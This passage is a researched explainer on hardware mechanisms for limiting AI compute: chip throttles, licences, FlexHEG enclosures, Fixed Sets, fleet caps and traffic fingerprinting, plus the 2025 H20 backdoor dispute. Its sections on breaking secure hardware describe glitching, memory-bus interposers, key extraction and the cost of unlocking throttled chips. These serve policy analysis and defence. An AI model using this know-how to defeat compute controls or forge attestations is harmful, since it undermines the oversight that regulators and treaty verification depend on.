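After a missed licence renewal, a chip that slows down would cause less damage than one that stops. According to Ansari, RAND described a form of offline licensing in which the chip falls back to 1% of its computing performance.

If the fallback slowed only arithmetic, a chip with no valid licence might still answer one user at normal speed. One percent of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed is about 20 trillion operations per second, three times what the chip needs to run the 70-billion-weight model for one user. To prevent normal-speed use without a licence, the fallback would have to slow memory access too.

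A FlexHEG device could also have a slow fallback mode that no later update can remove, so that owners know their chips will never become useless. Petrie and Aarne warn that the speed of this mode is hard to choose, because regulators lose much of their control if it is too high and the promise is worth little to owners if it is too low. The vendor also can't fix a security flaw discovered later in the fallback mode without the owner's cooperation.

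### How close these designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. He rated on-chip operation counting, FlexHEG and embedded off-switches as requiring R&D, which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He rated licensing built on the security features of existing chips as near-term, but a version that resists determined attackers as requiring R&D. He rated slowing or disabling chips remotely as requiring R&D technically and as speculative politically, because many countries would object to another state having that power.

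Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He didn't test any hardware. Some of the mechanisms he rated as deployable now, such as data centre inspections, don't need new chips.

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, which could help an inspector check an operator's claims. But power is a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip performs, so the prototype doesn't show that a guarantee processor could enforce a FLOP cap or a speed limit.

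Even a finished design would take years to reach most chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new circuits to all the leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in October 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

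A limit on answering speed would probably take longer to have its full effect than a limit on training. Chips too slow to train the newest models can still run finished ones, so an operator could keep using older chips that lack the limit to generate answers long after replacing them for training.

Petrie and Aarne thought in April 2025 that FlexHEG devices could be in use sooner, within two to four years, if they turned out to be easy to retrofit to existing systems. They proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work. They said the main uncertainty was how easily the parts would fit into modern data centres.

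### The designers' replies

Petrie and colleagues intend FlexHEG for risks from future, more capable AI systems, and they argue that work must begin early because the hardware takes years to develop. They expect some readers to find it excessive for the problems AI causes today, while others may think the danger is so close that it would arrive too late. They accept that either objection may be right but still consider the research worth funding. They are confident that some version is technically feasible, although early ones may have to compromise on security and on how detailed the rules can be.

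They also argue that partial success would be useful. Better chip security would help protect AI models from theft, and a less secure version might be good enough for regulation within one country. Even a small number of trusted devices could let governments test each other's models without revealing secrets. These are good reasons to fund research, but most concern security and verification and give little support to the claim that a chip could enforce a speed limit on its owner.

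In the 2024 firmware proposal, Petrie responds to the objection that the hardware doesn't exist yet by suggesting starting with a firmware version and using the same licence format for the later hardware. Regulators could then set up the approval process, issue licences and learn how often renewals fail while chipmakers work on circuits that are harder to bypass.

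## Limits per chip and the speed of a whole fleet

Even a licence check that nobody can break leaves the owner free to buy more chips. If an operator has $N$ chips with a limit of $r$ operations per second each, and its programs use a share $u$ of what the limit allows, the fleet's speed is

$$R = N \times r \times u$$

A limit on each chip fixes only $r$, the rate per chip. The operator can raise the number of chips, $N$, by buying more, and can often raise their utilization, $u$, as well. DeepSeek's H800s reached about 44% of their peak rate in training, so a meter that capped each chip at half its peak rate wouldn't have slowed them.

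Some buyers already make up for slow chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress valued the Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s at over $16 billion. Together, those chips have a 16-bit peak of about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Export controls are based on the assumption that buyers can be kept from combining weaker chips into a powerful system, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to stop them.

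### A cap on the speed of one AI system

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes a speed limit for whole systems in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. To prevent superintelligence, he would cap the computation used to train a model at $10^{27}$ FLOP and the rate at which it runs at $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Any model above either cap would be illegal until an international agreement raised that cap.

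Aguirre defines the running rate as the computation used to produce an AI's next output, divided by the time between outputs. The count includes every computation that could have changed the output, on any chip, traced back to where a person significantly changed the input. For one model answering at a steady rate, he says, the running rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster.

That approximation can be far off when a cluster serves many people. Suppose a company runs $10^{22}$ FLOP/s for a million users with separate conversations. The cluster runs at 100 times the cap, but each answer depends on only about $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, far below it. If a million AI agents use the same cluster and read one another's messages, each output may depend on all of them, and together they count as one system above the cap. The chips do much the same arithmetic in both cases, so counting the operations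 on each chip can't show whether the law is being broken.

How many chips it takes to reach the cap also depends on the number format, which the definition doesn't specify. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, so it would take 100,000 of them running at peak speed to reach the cap. With 4-bit numbers, it would take fewer than 7,000 Blackwell Ultra chips.

To enforce limits, Aguirre proposes that any cluster with fast links that can exceed $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, should need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive data on the cluster's activity along with its requests for more computation. The proposal therefore relies on controlling the cluster as well as the individual chip.

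### What it costs to buy the speed back

If a regulator limited each H100 to a tenth of its speed, an operator would need a million chips instead of 100,000 to reach $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. The table gives a rough estimate of the cost. It uses the H20 orders' average price of about $12,300 per chip and assumes construction costs of $10 million per megawatt and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also assumes that each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts at full speed and 1 kilowatt when slowed, so power falls much less than speed, as it did in the H200 tests.

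| | 100,000 chips at full speed | 1 million chips at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| Power | 130 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Buildings and power supply | $1.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Electricity per year | $70 million | $530 million |
| Floor space for the racks | 9,400 m² | 94,000 m² |

The limit adds almost $20 billion in initial costs and about $460 million a year for electricity. The floor space grows to about 13 football pitches, assuming four eight-chip servers per rack and 3 square metres per rack. At $30,000 each, the extra 900,000 chips would cost $27 billion instead of $11 billion.

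A per-chip limit therefore makes a fast fleet much more expensive without making it impossible. Most companies could not afford a large fleet, but the H20 orders show that some buyers will spend billions on slowed chips. The limit would also delay those buyers, since a gigawatt site takes years to build. Such a site is also hard to hide.

The limit is much stronger when chips are scarce, because a company that can't get more chips can't compensate for slower ones. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese technology companies repeatedly name a shortage of AI chips as their biggest bottleneck. If every accelerator in the world were limited to a tenth of its speed, total capacity would also fall to a tenth and would recover only as factories made more chips.

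More chips can also speed up a single answer. An H100 with a tenth of its memory bandwidth could generate at most 4.8 tokens per second with the 70 GB model from the earlier examples, compared with 48 at full bandwidth. Ten such chips could each hold a tenth of the weights and read that share in 21 milliseconds per token, the same time one full-speed chip needs to read all the weights. In a model with 80 layers, the chips would have to exchange results about 160 times per token. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, this would add 1.6 milliseconds per token, and the ten chips would still generate about 44 tokens per second.

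### Limiting the total

A regulator could cap the number of chips an operator can have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule does something similar for a whole country by tying the amount exported to China to US sales. The rule counts the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips, which matters because the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts an H200 at about six times the computing power of an H20.

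A company can rent chips as well as own them, so counting the chips it owns isn't enough. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud provider can divide its work among several providers or countries. The regulator would need to combine the providers' records to find the customer's total.

A regulator could also issue usage allowances that draw on a single total for all of an operator's chips. A cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s comes to $8.64 \times 10^{24}$ operations per day. An operator with 100,000 H100s could use that total by running them at full speed all day. If it bought 900,000 more, the total would stay the same and each chip would get a tenth as much.

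A daily total for the whole fleet allows bursts, just as a daily allowance for one chip does. Without individual speed limits, the million chips could run at ten times the cap and use up the total in 2.4 hours. The regulator would also have to know which chips work for the same operator, since a company could apply through several subsidiaries.

### The Fixed Set

Another approach is to restrict which chips may exchange data at high speed. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed this in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, describes how it would work.

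In a Fixed Set, the manufacturer assembles a set number of chips into a pod. Each chip may use its fast links only with the other chips in that pod, and the pod's connection to the outside is much slower. A tamper-resistant security circuit checks the connections, and the chips shut down if they detect changed firmware or an added chip. The A800 and H800, by contrast, had slower links, but their owners could connect as many of the chips as they liked.

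The same paper describes a more flexible version in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that may communicate. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The cap would have to apply to the whole group. If each chip were only limited to exchanging data with six neighbours, data could still pass from neighbour to neighbour through a network of any size.

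Enforcing either version is difficult because no single component can monitor the whole cluster. A chip or network switch can detect only its direct connections. Cluster management software can detect more, but an owner might easily tamper with it. The paper suggests encrypting all data that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to chips in the permitted group. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the host computer, but its NVLink ports would probably need them too.

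Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a pod needs a secure way to accept replacements. An owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and use the replacements to enlarge the pod. The paper leaves this problem open.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, part of the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, lists fixed sets and restricted bandwidth among the possible features of a more secure class of export chips. Both would be meant to make a chip less useful in a forbidden place or for a forbidden use.

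### Where to set the limit on links

A Fixed Set needs a pod size and a limit on outside bandwidth, both of which the 2025 paper lists as open research questions. The paper says that cluster limits could still allow smaller-scale training and inference, but gives no measurements. Nobody seems to have shown which threshold would stop large AI systems without blocking legitimate computing.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard. A pod of 256 H100s could be training its own copy of a 70-billion-weight model and averaging its corrections with other pods. In 16-bit form, those corrections come to 140 GB in each direction. The same pod could instead be serving a finished model at the 22,300 tokens per second per server that LMSYS measured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the standard web format adds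 about 200 bytes to each token.

| Work done by the pod | Outgoing data |
|---|---|
| Training, averaging after every 20-second step | 7,000 MB/s |
| Training, averaging after every 500 steps | 14 MB/s |
| Answering users, standard web format | about 143 MB/s |
| Answering users, 4 bytes per token | about 3 MB/s |

A limit of 1,000 MB/s would block ordinary training across pods without affecting inference, but it would allow training in which the pods average their weights only every 500 steps. A limit of 10 MB/s would slow that training too, but by less than a third if the pods exchanged data while computing. It would also force the operator to use a more compact format for answers, and loading a new 140 GB model at that speed would take almost four hours.

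It is uncertain how well the largest models would train with such infrequent averaging, but according to the 2025 paper, decentralized training will probably become a greater problem for link limits as the methods improve. An owner might also need to defeat the limits on only a few chips, which could carry the averaged corrections between pods while all the others kept to their limits.

Parallel inference is even harder to restrict. Each pod can hold a complete copy of the model, so a thousand pods can serve a thousand times as many users as one pod without exchanging any data. Agents in different pods can also cooperate by sending text, which takes very little bandwidth. A Fixed Set therefore couldn't enforce Aguirre's cap on a group of agents that work together.

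A delay on the connections between pods could limit how fast a single answer appears, if each chip also had a speed limit. Eight H100s limited to a tenth of their memory bandwidth could generate about 36 tokens per second with the 70 GB model, assuming the same exchange delay as before. To go faster, an operator would have to split each layer across several pods, which would then exchange data 160 times per token. With a one-millisecond delay between pods, those exchanges alone would take 160 milliseconds per token and keep the speed below about six tokens per second. Users would hardly notice a one-millisecond delay in an ordinary reply.

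Imposing a minimum delay might therefore work better than capping bandwidth for this purpose, although nobody seems to have tested it. The delay would barely slow training that rarely exchanges data. It would also slow large scientific simulations, such as weather models, in which thousands of chips exchange results at every step.

### Chips sold without a limit

All of these fleet limits have to account for chips already in use. The firmware licences in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* could cover only some of them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose starting with a census of these chips, based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registers. Owners would then register their chips, and manufacturers would recall some to add FlexHEG devices.

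Inspectors would visit randomly chosen sites to check that the registered owner still had the chips and hadn't built an unregistered cluster. Location verification could help detect chips that had moved. Governments could allow small clusters of uncontrolled chips and lower the size limit if oversight worked badly. Aarne and Petrie also want to register chip factories and some of their equipment, because a country could otherwise keep making chips without the devices.

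Aarne and Petrie think a census could cover most data-centre chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own the great majority and have to keep export records. Counting the rest would be much harder. A government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and no census could prove that the government had no secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for such sites, for example by looking for unexplained buildings in satellite images.

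Consumer GPUs would probably be exempt as long as nobody could stockpile them for large clusters. Inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary buyers. A small tax on fast networking or on the ability to run any program could encourage manufacturers to sell more restricted devices, like game consoles. Other proposals also focus on data centres. CNAS (2024) would put limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs only if export controls came to cover them, and the draft US Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

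The exemption leaves a larger gap for a speed limit than for a limit on training. About 60,000 RTX 5090s have a combined 4-bit peak of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s and would cost $120 million at the launch price of about $2,000 each. The cards lack fast links to each other, so they are poor for training a large model, but each can run its own copy of a small one. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could buy enough cards for a large cluster without being noticed. They also argue that malicious users of consumer cards probably couldn't get the weights of powerful models. This second argument doesn't apply to models with published weights, such as DeepSeek's.

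### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

An inspector also needs evidence of what the registered chips have been doing. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed collecting it from the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, without changing the chips.

A gateway device on the cables calculates a hash of all the data that passes in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and records when each one arrived. The operator has to keep the data. Later, the inspector can pick some hashes and ask for the matching data. A separate, secure facility reruns the work and checks that it produces the recorded answers, without showing the operator's secrets to the inspector.

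The device also has to stop the operator from hiding results in ordinary traffic. It evens out the timing of the data packets and overwrites the parts of their headers that could carry a secret message. Both sides contribute to the random numbers used for this, so neither controls them. Optical splitters let the operator see everything the inspector receives, and neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

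Cankaya and colleagues want the design to work for data centres with 100,000 accelerators or more. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Storage could be a larger expense for the operator, because a single 100-gigabit link running at full capacity carries about 1.1 petabytes per day in one direction.

For a speed limit, the timestamps could show how many tokens per second left the building but, as with a monitored network card, not how many tokens agents exchanged inside. The device also can't prevent a secret computation, only make it hard to get the results out. Even that relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no other cable or transmitter bypasses the device. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared chips "fully outside" the scope of their work. A company could pass every check at its registered data centre and run a second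 fleet elsewhere.

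## What it costs to break secure hardware

A limit on a fleet works only if each registered chip stays within its own limit, but the owner can open and alter those chips in private. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG devices to be secure enough that getting around them would cost most owners more than they would gain, though they don't claim the devices would withstand every attack. Whether a throttle meets that standard depends on who attacks it, what the attack costs and how many chips it unlocks.

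### Hobbyists, firms and states

The table is a rough guide to what different attackers could bring to the job.

| Attacker | Equipment | People and time | Chips at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Second-hand instruments and home-made circuit boards | One person or a small group, sometimes for years | One to a few dozen |
| Firm | A professional electronics laboratory | A few trusted employees, for months | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
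| State | Its own chip-analysis laboratories, perhaps access to the chip's designers or factory | Hundreds of specialists in secret, thousands openly | Up to millions |

The staff numbers for states are based on Petrie and Aarne. A firm has to keep its group small because any employee could report it. The risk of being reported isn't always much protection against cheating, since dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig the company's cars to pass emissions tests.

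Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers and leaves out hobbyists. He expects commercial companies to look mostly for logical flaws, such as weak firmware checks or mistakes in how a chip validates its licence. Well-funded non-state groups in countries with lax enforcement could also attack selected chips physically, using tools anyone can buy. Nation-states have laboratories that can take a chip apart and change its circuits.

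Petrie designed his embedded off-switches mainly against a secret, non-state project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips with a budget of about $1 billion. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100. No company would spend that much to save money, but a group that can't buy unrestricted chips might.

### Attacks on security processors

Attackers can sometimes make a chip's security processor skip or incorrectly perform a signature check by disturbing the chip's power supply. Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, described this type of attack as inexpensive and applicable to most chips, and used it to defeat a consumer device with hardened security. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reported a similar attack on the security processor in AMD's server chips. The attack exposed secrets that an attacker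 could also use against other machines without physical access to them.

Microsoft's Xbox One, a games console from 2013, took much longer to break. Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) explains that Microsoft designed it to resist its own users, because people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer of software separately, so breaking one version wouldn't help with the next. The exception was the first code the security processor runs, which the factory builds permanently into the chip.

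Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated that code in 2026, about 12 years after the console's release. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes custom equipment and automated campaigns of up to millions of restarts, an effort beyond most development teams, but doesn't give a cost. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports Gaasedelen's view that Microsoft can't patch the flaw. But the attack works only on the original console and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026).

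A throttle that lasted 12 years would easily outlive the accelerator's usefulness for developing the most advanced models. But the comparison with the Xbox makes throttles look more secure than they are likely to be, because attackers had less to gain from breaking the Xbox. Each console cost a few hundred dollars, and no company stood to gain millions by unlocking ten thousand of them.

### Attacks on server memory

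Confidential computing lets customers run programs on a server without trusting its operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. A speed limit could depend on similar statements, such as the signed usage reports in Petrie's firmware design.

Two groups of university researchers defeated these protections in 2025 with small devices connected to a server's memory. KU Leuven reported that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham built one of the devices, Battering RAM, for under 50 euros. It worked on Intel and AMD servers. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's protection, needed only $10 worth of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, but the manufacturers fixed it in software.

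In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The team extracted a signing key from an Intel machine officially listed as fully up to date, which let them forge attestations on any other processor. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with a statement from a different computer while running their programs without any protection.

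The manufacturers don't plan to stop such attacks on current chips. Intel said Battering RAM was outside the scope of its memory encryption, though an optional mode on newer processors gives some extra protection. Intel repeated that position for the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no countermeasures, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

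The manufacturers' position makes sense for a cloud service whose operator guards the building, but under a speed limit the operator is the likely attacker. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on a remedy that Chuang and colleagues describe, trusting only processors known to be in secure data centres.

Neither attack would make a throttled accelerator run faster. The researchers targeted the server's main processor and its memory. An accelerator's memory is much harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the chip. But an owner who can forge signed reports could hide a violation or obtain licences that the chip doesn't qualify for. The results also weaken the case for Ansari's tiers, because a hobbyist can now easily afford the equipment for some physical attacks. Skilled labour is still expensive, and the published prices don't include the researchers' time.

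### Reading and altering the silicon

Chip manufacturers look for defects by opening chips, measuring signals inside them, and cutting or adding connections with a focused ion beam. A state could use the same equipment to read a secret from a chip or bypass its throttle.

Petrie points out that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the smallest features on advanced AI chips. Better tools exist, but nobody seems to have published what it would cost to unlock an accelerator with them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best available secure enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

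Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. He worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacturing, because every chip in the production run would then contain it. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the published design.

### Breaks that spread and breaks that don't

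The cost of the first break matters less than what the attacker has to do to the next chip.

| Work needed on each further chip | Examples | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software | Bypasses of Nvidia's mining limiter, the 2026 unlocking of the CMP 170HX | Anyone who downloads it |
| Using a secret taken from another machine | TEE.fail | Anyone who gets the secret, until others stop accepting it |
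| Repeating physical work | The Xbox One attack, rebuilt RTX 5090D boards | Owners with the equipment and skill |

If all chips of a model share one secret key, a laboratory could spend millions reading it from a single chip and then use it on all the others without repeating the physical work. Designers can prevent this by giving each chip its own key. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip.

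The regulator's signing key then becomes the most valuable target, since a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock every chip.

Separate keys don't help if the same program can extract each of them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server processors that extracts the root secret behind the keys they use to sign attestations. An attacker could run it on a thousand such servers without opening any of them.

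### When an attack pays

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a law limits accelerators to half speed, and a full-speed accelerator is worth $25,000. Removing the throttle is then worth $12,500 per chip. An attack costs $D$ = $5 million to develop and $c$ = $500 per chip to carry out. If $v$ is the value of removing the throttle, the attack pays when the number of chips exceeds

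$$\frac{D}{v-c} = \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{12{,}500-500} \approx 417$$

A hobbyist with two chips would spend $5 million to gain $24,000. A company with 10,000 chips would make $115 million after all costs.

The next table changes only the cost per chip.

| Cost per chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $0 | 400 |
| $500 | 417 |
| $5,000 | 667 |
| $10,000 | 2,000 |
| $12,500 or more | The attack never pays |

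Making an attack cost $500 per chip does little to deter a large company, but it does more to deter hobbyists. Once someone publishes a software break, a hobbyist can use it for free, whereas a physical attack still requires tools, skill and $500 for each chip. To deter a large company, the designer has to raise the cost per chip close to what the extra speed is worth.

One way to do that is to make the attack likely to ruin the chip. Suppose one attempt in ten destroys an accelerator, and the owner buys another throttled one for $25,000. The average gain per attempt falls from $12,000 to

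$$0.9 \times 12{,}500 - 500 - 0.1 \times 25{,}000 = \$8{,}250$$

and the company needs about 606 attempts to break even. If a third of the attempts destroyed the chip, the attack would never pay. Petrie would therefore place security circuits right next to circuits that the chip needs for its work, so that an attempt to cut out one could damage the other.

The time it takes to unlock each chip also protects the limit. If each chip took one working day at a specialized workbench, a company would need 40 workbenches to unlock 10,000 chips in a year, and the chips would lose value in the meantime.

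A chip's price can be a poor measure of what speed is worth. For a state that can't import more accelerators, doubling the speed of the ones it has might be worth far more than $12,500 per chip.

### The chance of getting caught

A company also has to consider the penalty. If the chance of detection is $p$ and the penalty is $F$, the expected profit from unlocking $n$ chips is

$$n(v-c) - D - pF$$

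For the company with 10,000 chips, the first two terms come to $115 million. To make the attack unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $1.15 billion if the chance of detection were 10%, or $230 million if it were 50%. The chips cost $250 million, so a regulator with a 50% chance of catching the company could deter it just by threatening to confiscate them.

Better inspections can therefore replace very large fines or make up for a throttle that is cheap to remove. But they don't deter a buyer of smuggled chips whom the regulator can't find. For that buyer, $p$ is close to zero, so only the difficulty of the attack deters them.

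### Sensors, enclosures and self-disabling chips

A FlexHEG enclosure has to detect when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne describe walls that contain a fine mesh of conductors. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a circuit inside measures continuously. Other sensors can detect unusual voltages, laser light, radiation and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them running when the owner unplugs the device.

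The enclosure can also supply the device's secret key. Small manufacturing differences make each mesh electrically unique, and the device can calculate the key from those differences whenever it needs it. Damaging the mesh destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign reports or decrypt its firmware. But if all chips of a model use the same firmware, a single leaked copy might let an attacker restart every damaged device. Calculating the key can also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

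Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to disable the accelerator after an intrusion: overloading critical circuits with stored electric charge, setting one-time switches throughout the chip, or igniting a small amount of heat-producing material on its surface. Only the one-time switches would require changes deep in the chip's design.

False alarms are expensive when chips disable themselves. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators worth $25,000 each, one false alarm per thousand chips per year would destroy $2.5 million worth of working hardware each year.

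Enclosures of this kind already protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the FIPS 140 security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce much more heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through the protective wall or carry heat across it. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam, which lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool, or a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

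Secure enclosures also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. If an enclosure held a whole rack, technicians would often want to open it, and an attacker who got through one wall would reach every chip inside. Smaller enclosures avoid this but need a separate design for each type of accelerator. A manufacturer could also seal spare chips inside a large enclosure, so that the system could keep working after several chips had failed.

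### Tamper-evidence or tamper-proofing

For verifying treaties, Ansari accepts hardware that is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as do Petrie and Aarne. An attack on such hardware may succeed, as long as it leaves traces. Ansari compares this standard with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and check records of nuclear material but don't physically prevent a state from misusing it.

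The standard suits a speed limit because a worthwhile violation involves many chips. Suppose the company unlocks only 417 of its 10,000 accelerators, just enough to break even. If inspectors examine 60 at random and recognize every altered chip they see, their chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0417)^{60} \approx 92\%$$

If they recognize only half of the alterations, the chance is still 72%. The company could report its altered chips as lost or broken, but hundreds of missing accelerators would also be suspicious. Simple seals and cameras might therefore be enough, and Petrie and Aarne expect them to be faster to develop than enclosures that disable the chip. They acknowledge that experts can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do so unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's chips.

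The seals have to cover every part that an attack could use. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can work without leaving a trace, so an inspector who later checked only the processor would find nothing wrong. Seals also can't reveal a backdoor built in at the factory, because nobody has altered the chip since.

Inspectors also have to come often enough to catch tampering before a training run ends. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months. With annual inspections, a company could remove its throttles, finish a similar training run and have its model in use months before anyone examined the chips. It would still face the penalty, but the regulator couldn't undo the training.

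The main objection is that this approach fails where inspectors can't get in. Ansari notes that the atomic agency works with the consent of the states it inspects. A government that withdrew its consent could break the seals openly, and other countries would learn nothing new from the traces. Petrie and Aarne call such a government an overt adversary and accept that tamper-evidence isn't enough to enforce limits on it. They would instead use enclosures that disable the chip.

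They also argue that imperfect verification can still deter violations, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where short-notice inspections made secret violations harder. The precedent is weak because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

A mechanism that disables the chip would stop an overt adversary only if the adversary couldn't disable the mechanism first. A state that had openly broken its treaty could assign thousands of experts to the problem, ruin as many chips as it could spare and use any successful method on the rest of its fleet. It wouldn't have to fear inspections, so its only expenses would be the labor and the ruined chips.

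## 2025–2026: Why buyers distrust chips that a vendor could control

A government that doesn't want a foreign limit on its computers can refuse to buy the chips, which is easier than breaking the limit in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator told Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slowed accelerator that Nvidia had made for Chinese customers. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device. Nobody seems to have published evidence that the H20 has one, and the dispute grew out of a bill in the U.S. Congress that hadn't become law.

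### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025 to help the US government find smuggled AI chips. Smugglers typically use a shell company to import the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

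The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

The bill allowed for throttles without naming them. It required the Commerce and Defense departments to assess further mechanisms within a year, including ways to check what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally. CSIS names throttling as one of the possibilities. The assessment also had to cover each method's effect on performance, the new vulnerabilities it might create and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. Commerce could then make the mechanisms it chose compulsory within another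 two years.

In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

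### What China alleged and what Nvidia denied

Ten days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. According to Geopolitechs' translation of its statement, the regulator said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It told the company to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents.

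The lawmakers had called for tracking, but only for future exports. The experts' claim, as the regulator reported it, was about what Nvidia could build, which doesn't show what it had put in a particular chip. The statement didn't name the experts, identify a flaw or describe a test.

Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and don't let anyone access or control them remotely. The following week it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

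That post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also aimed at Washington. It argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers", because anyone who gained control of it could use it against every customer. Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could spread beyond AI companies. The post compares building in such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

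Its historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, which put users off, and researchers also found flaws in it. CSIS adds that European and Asian companies advertised their own products as more private.

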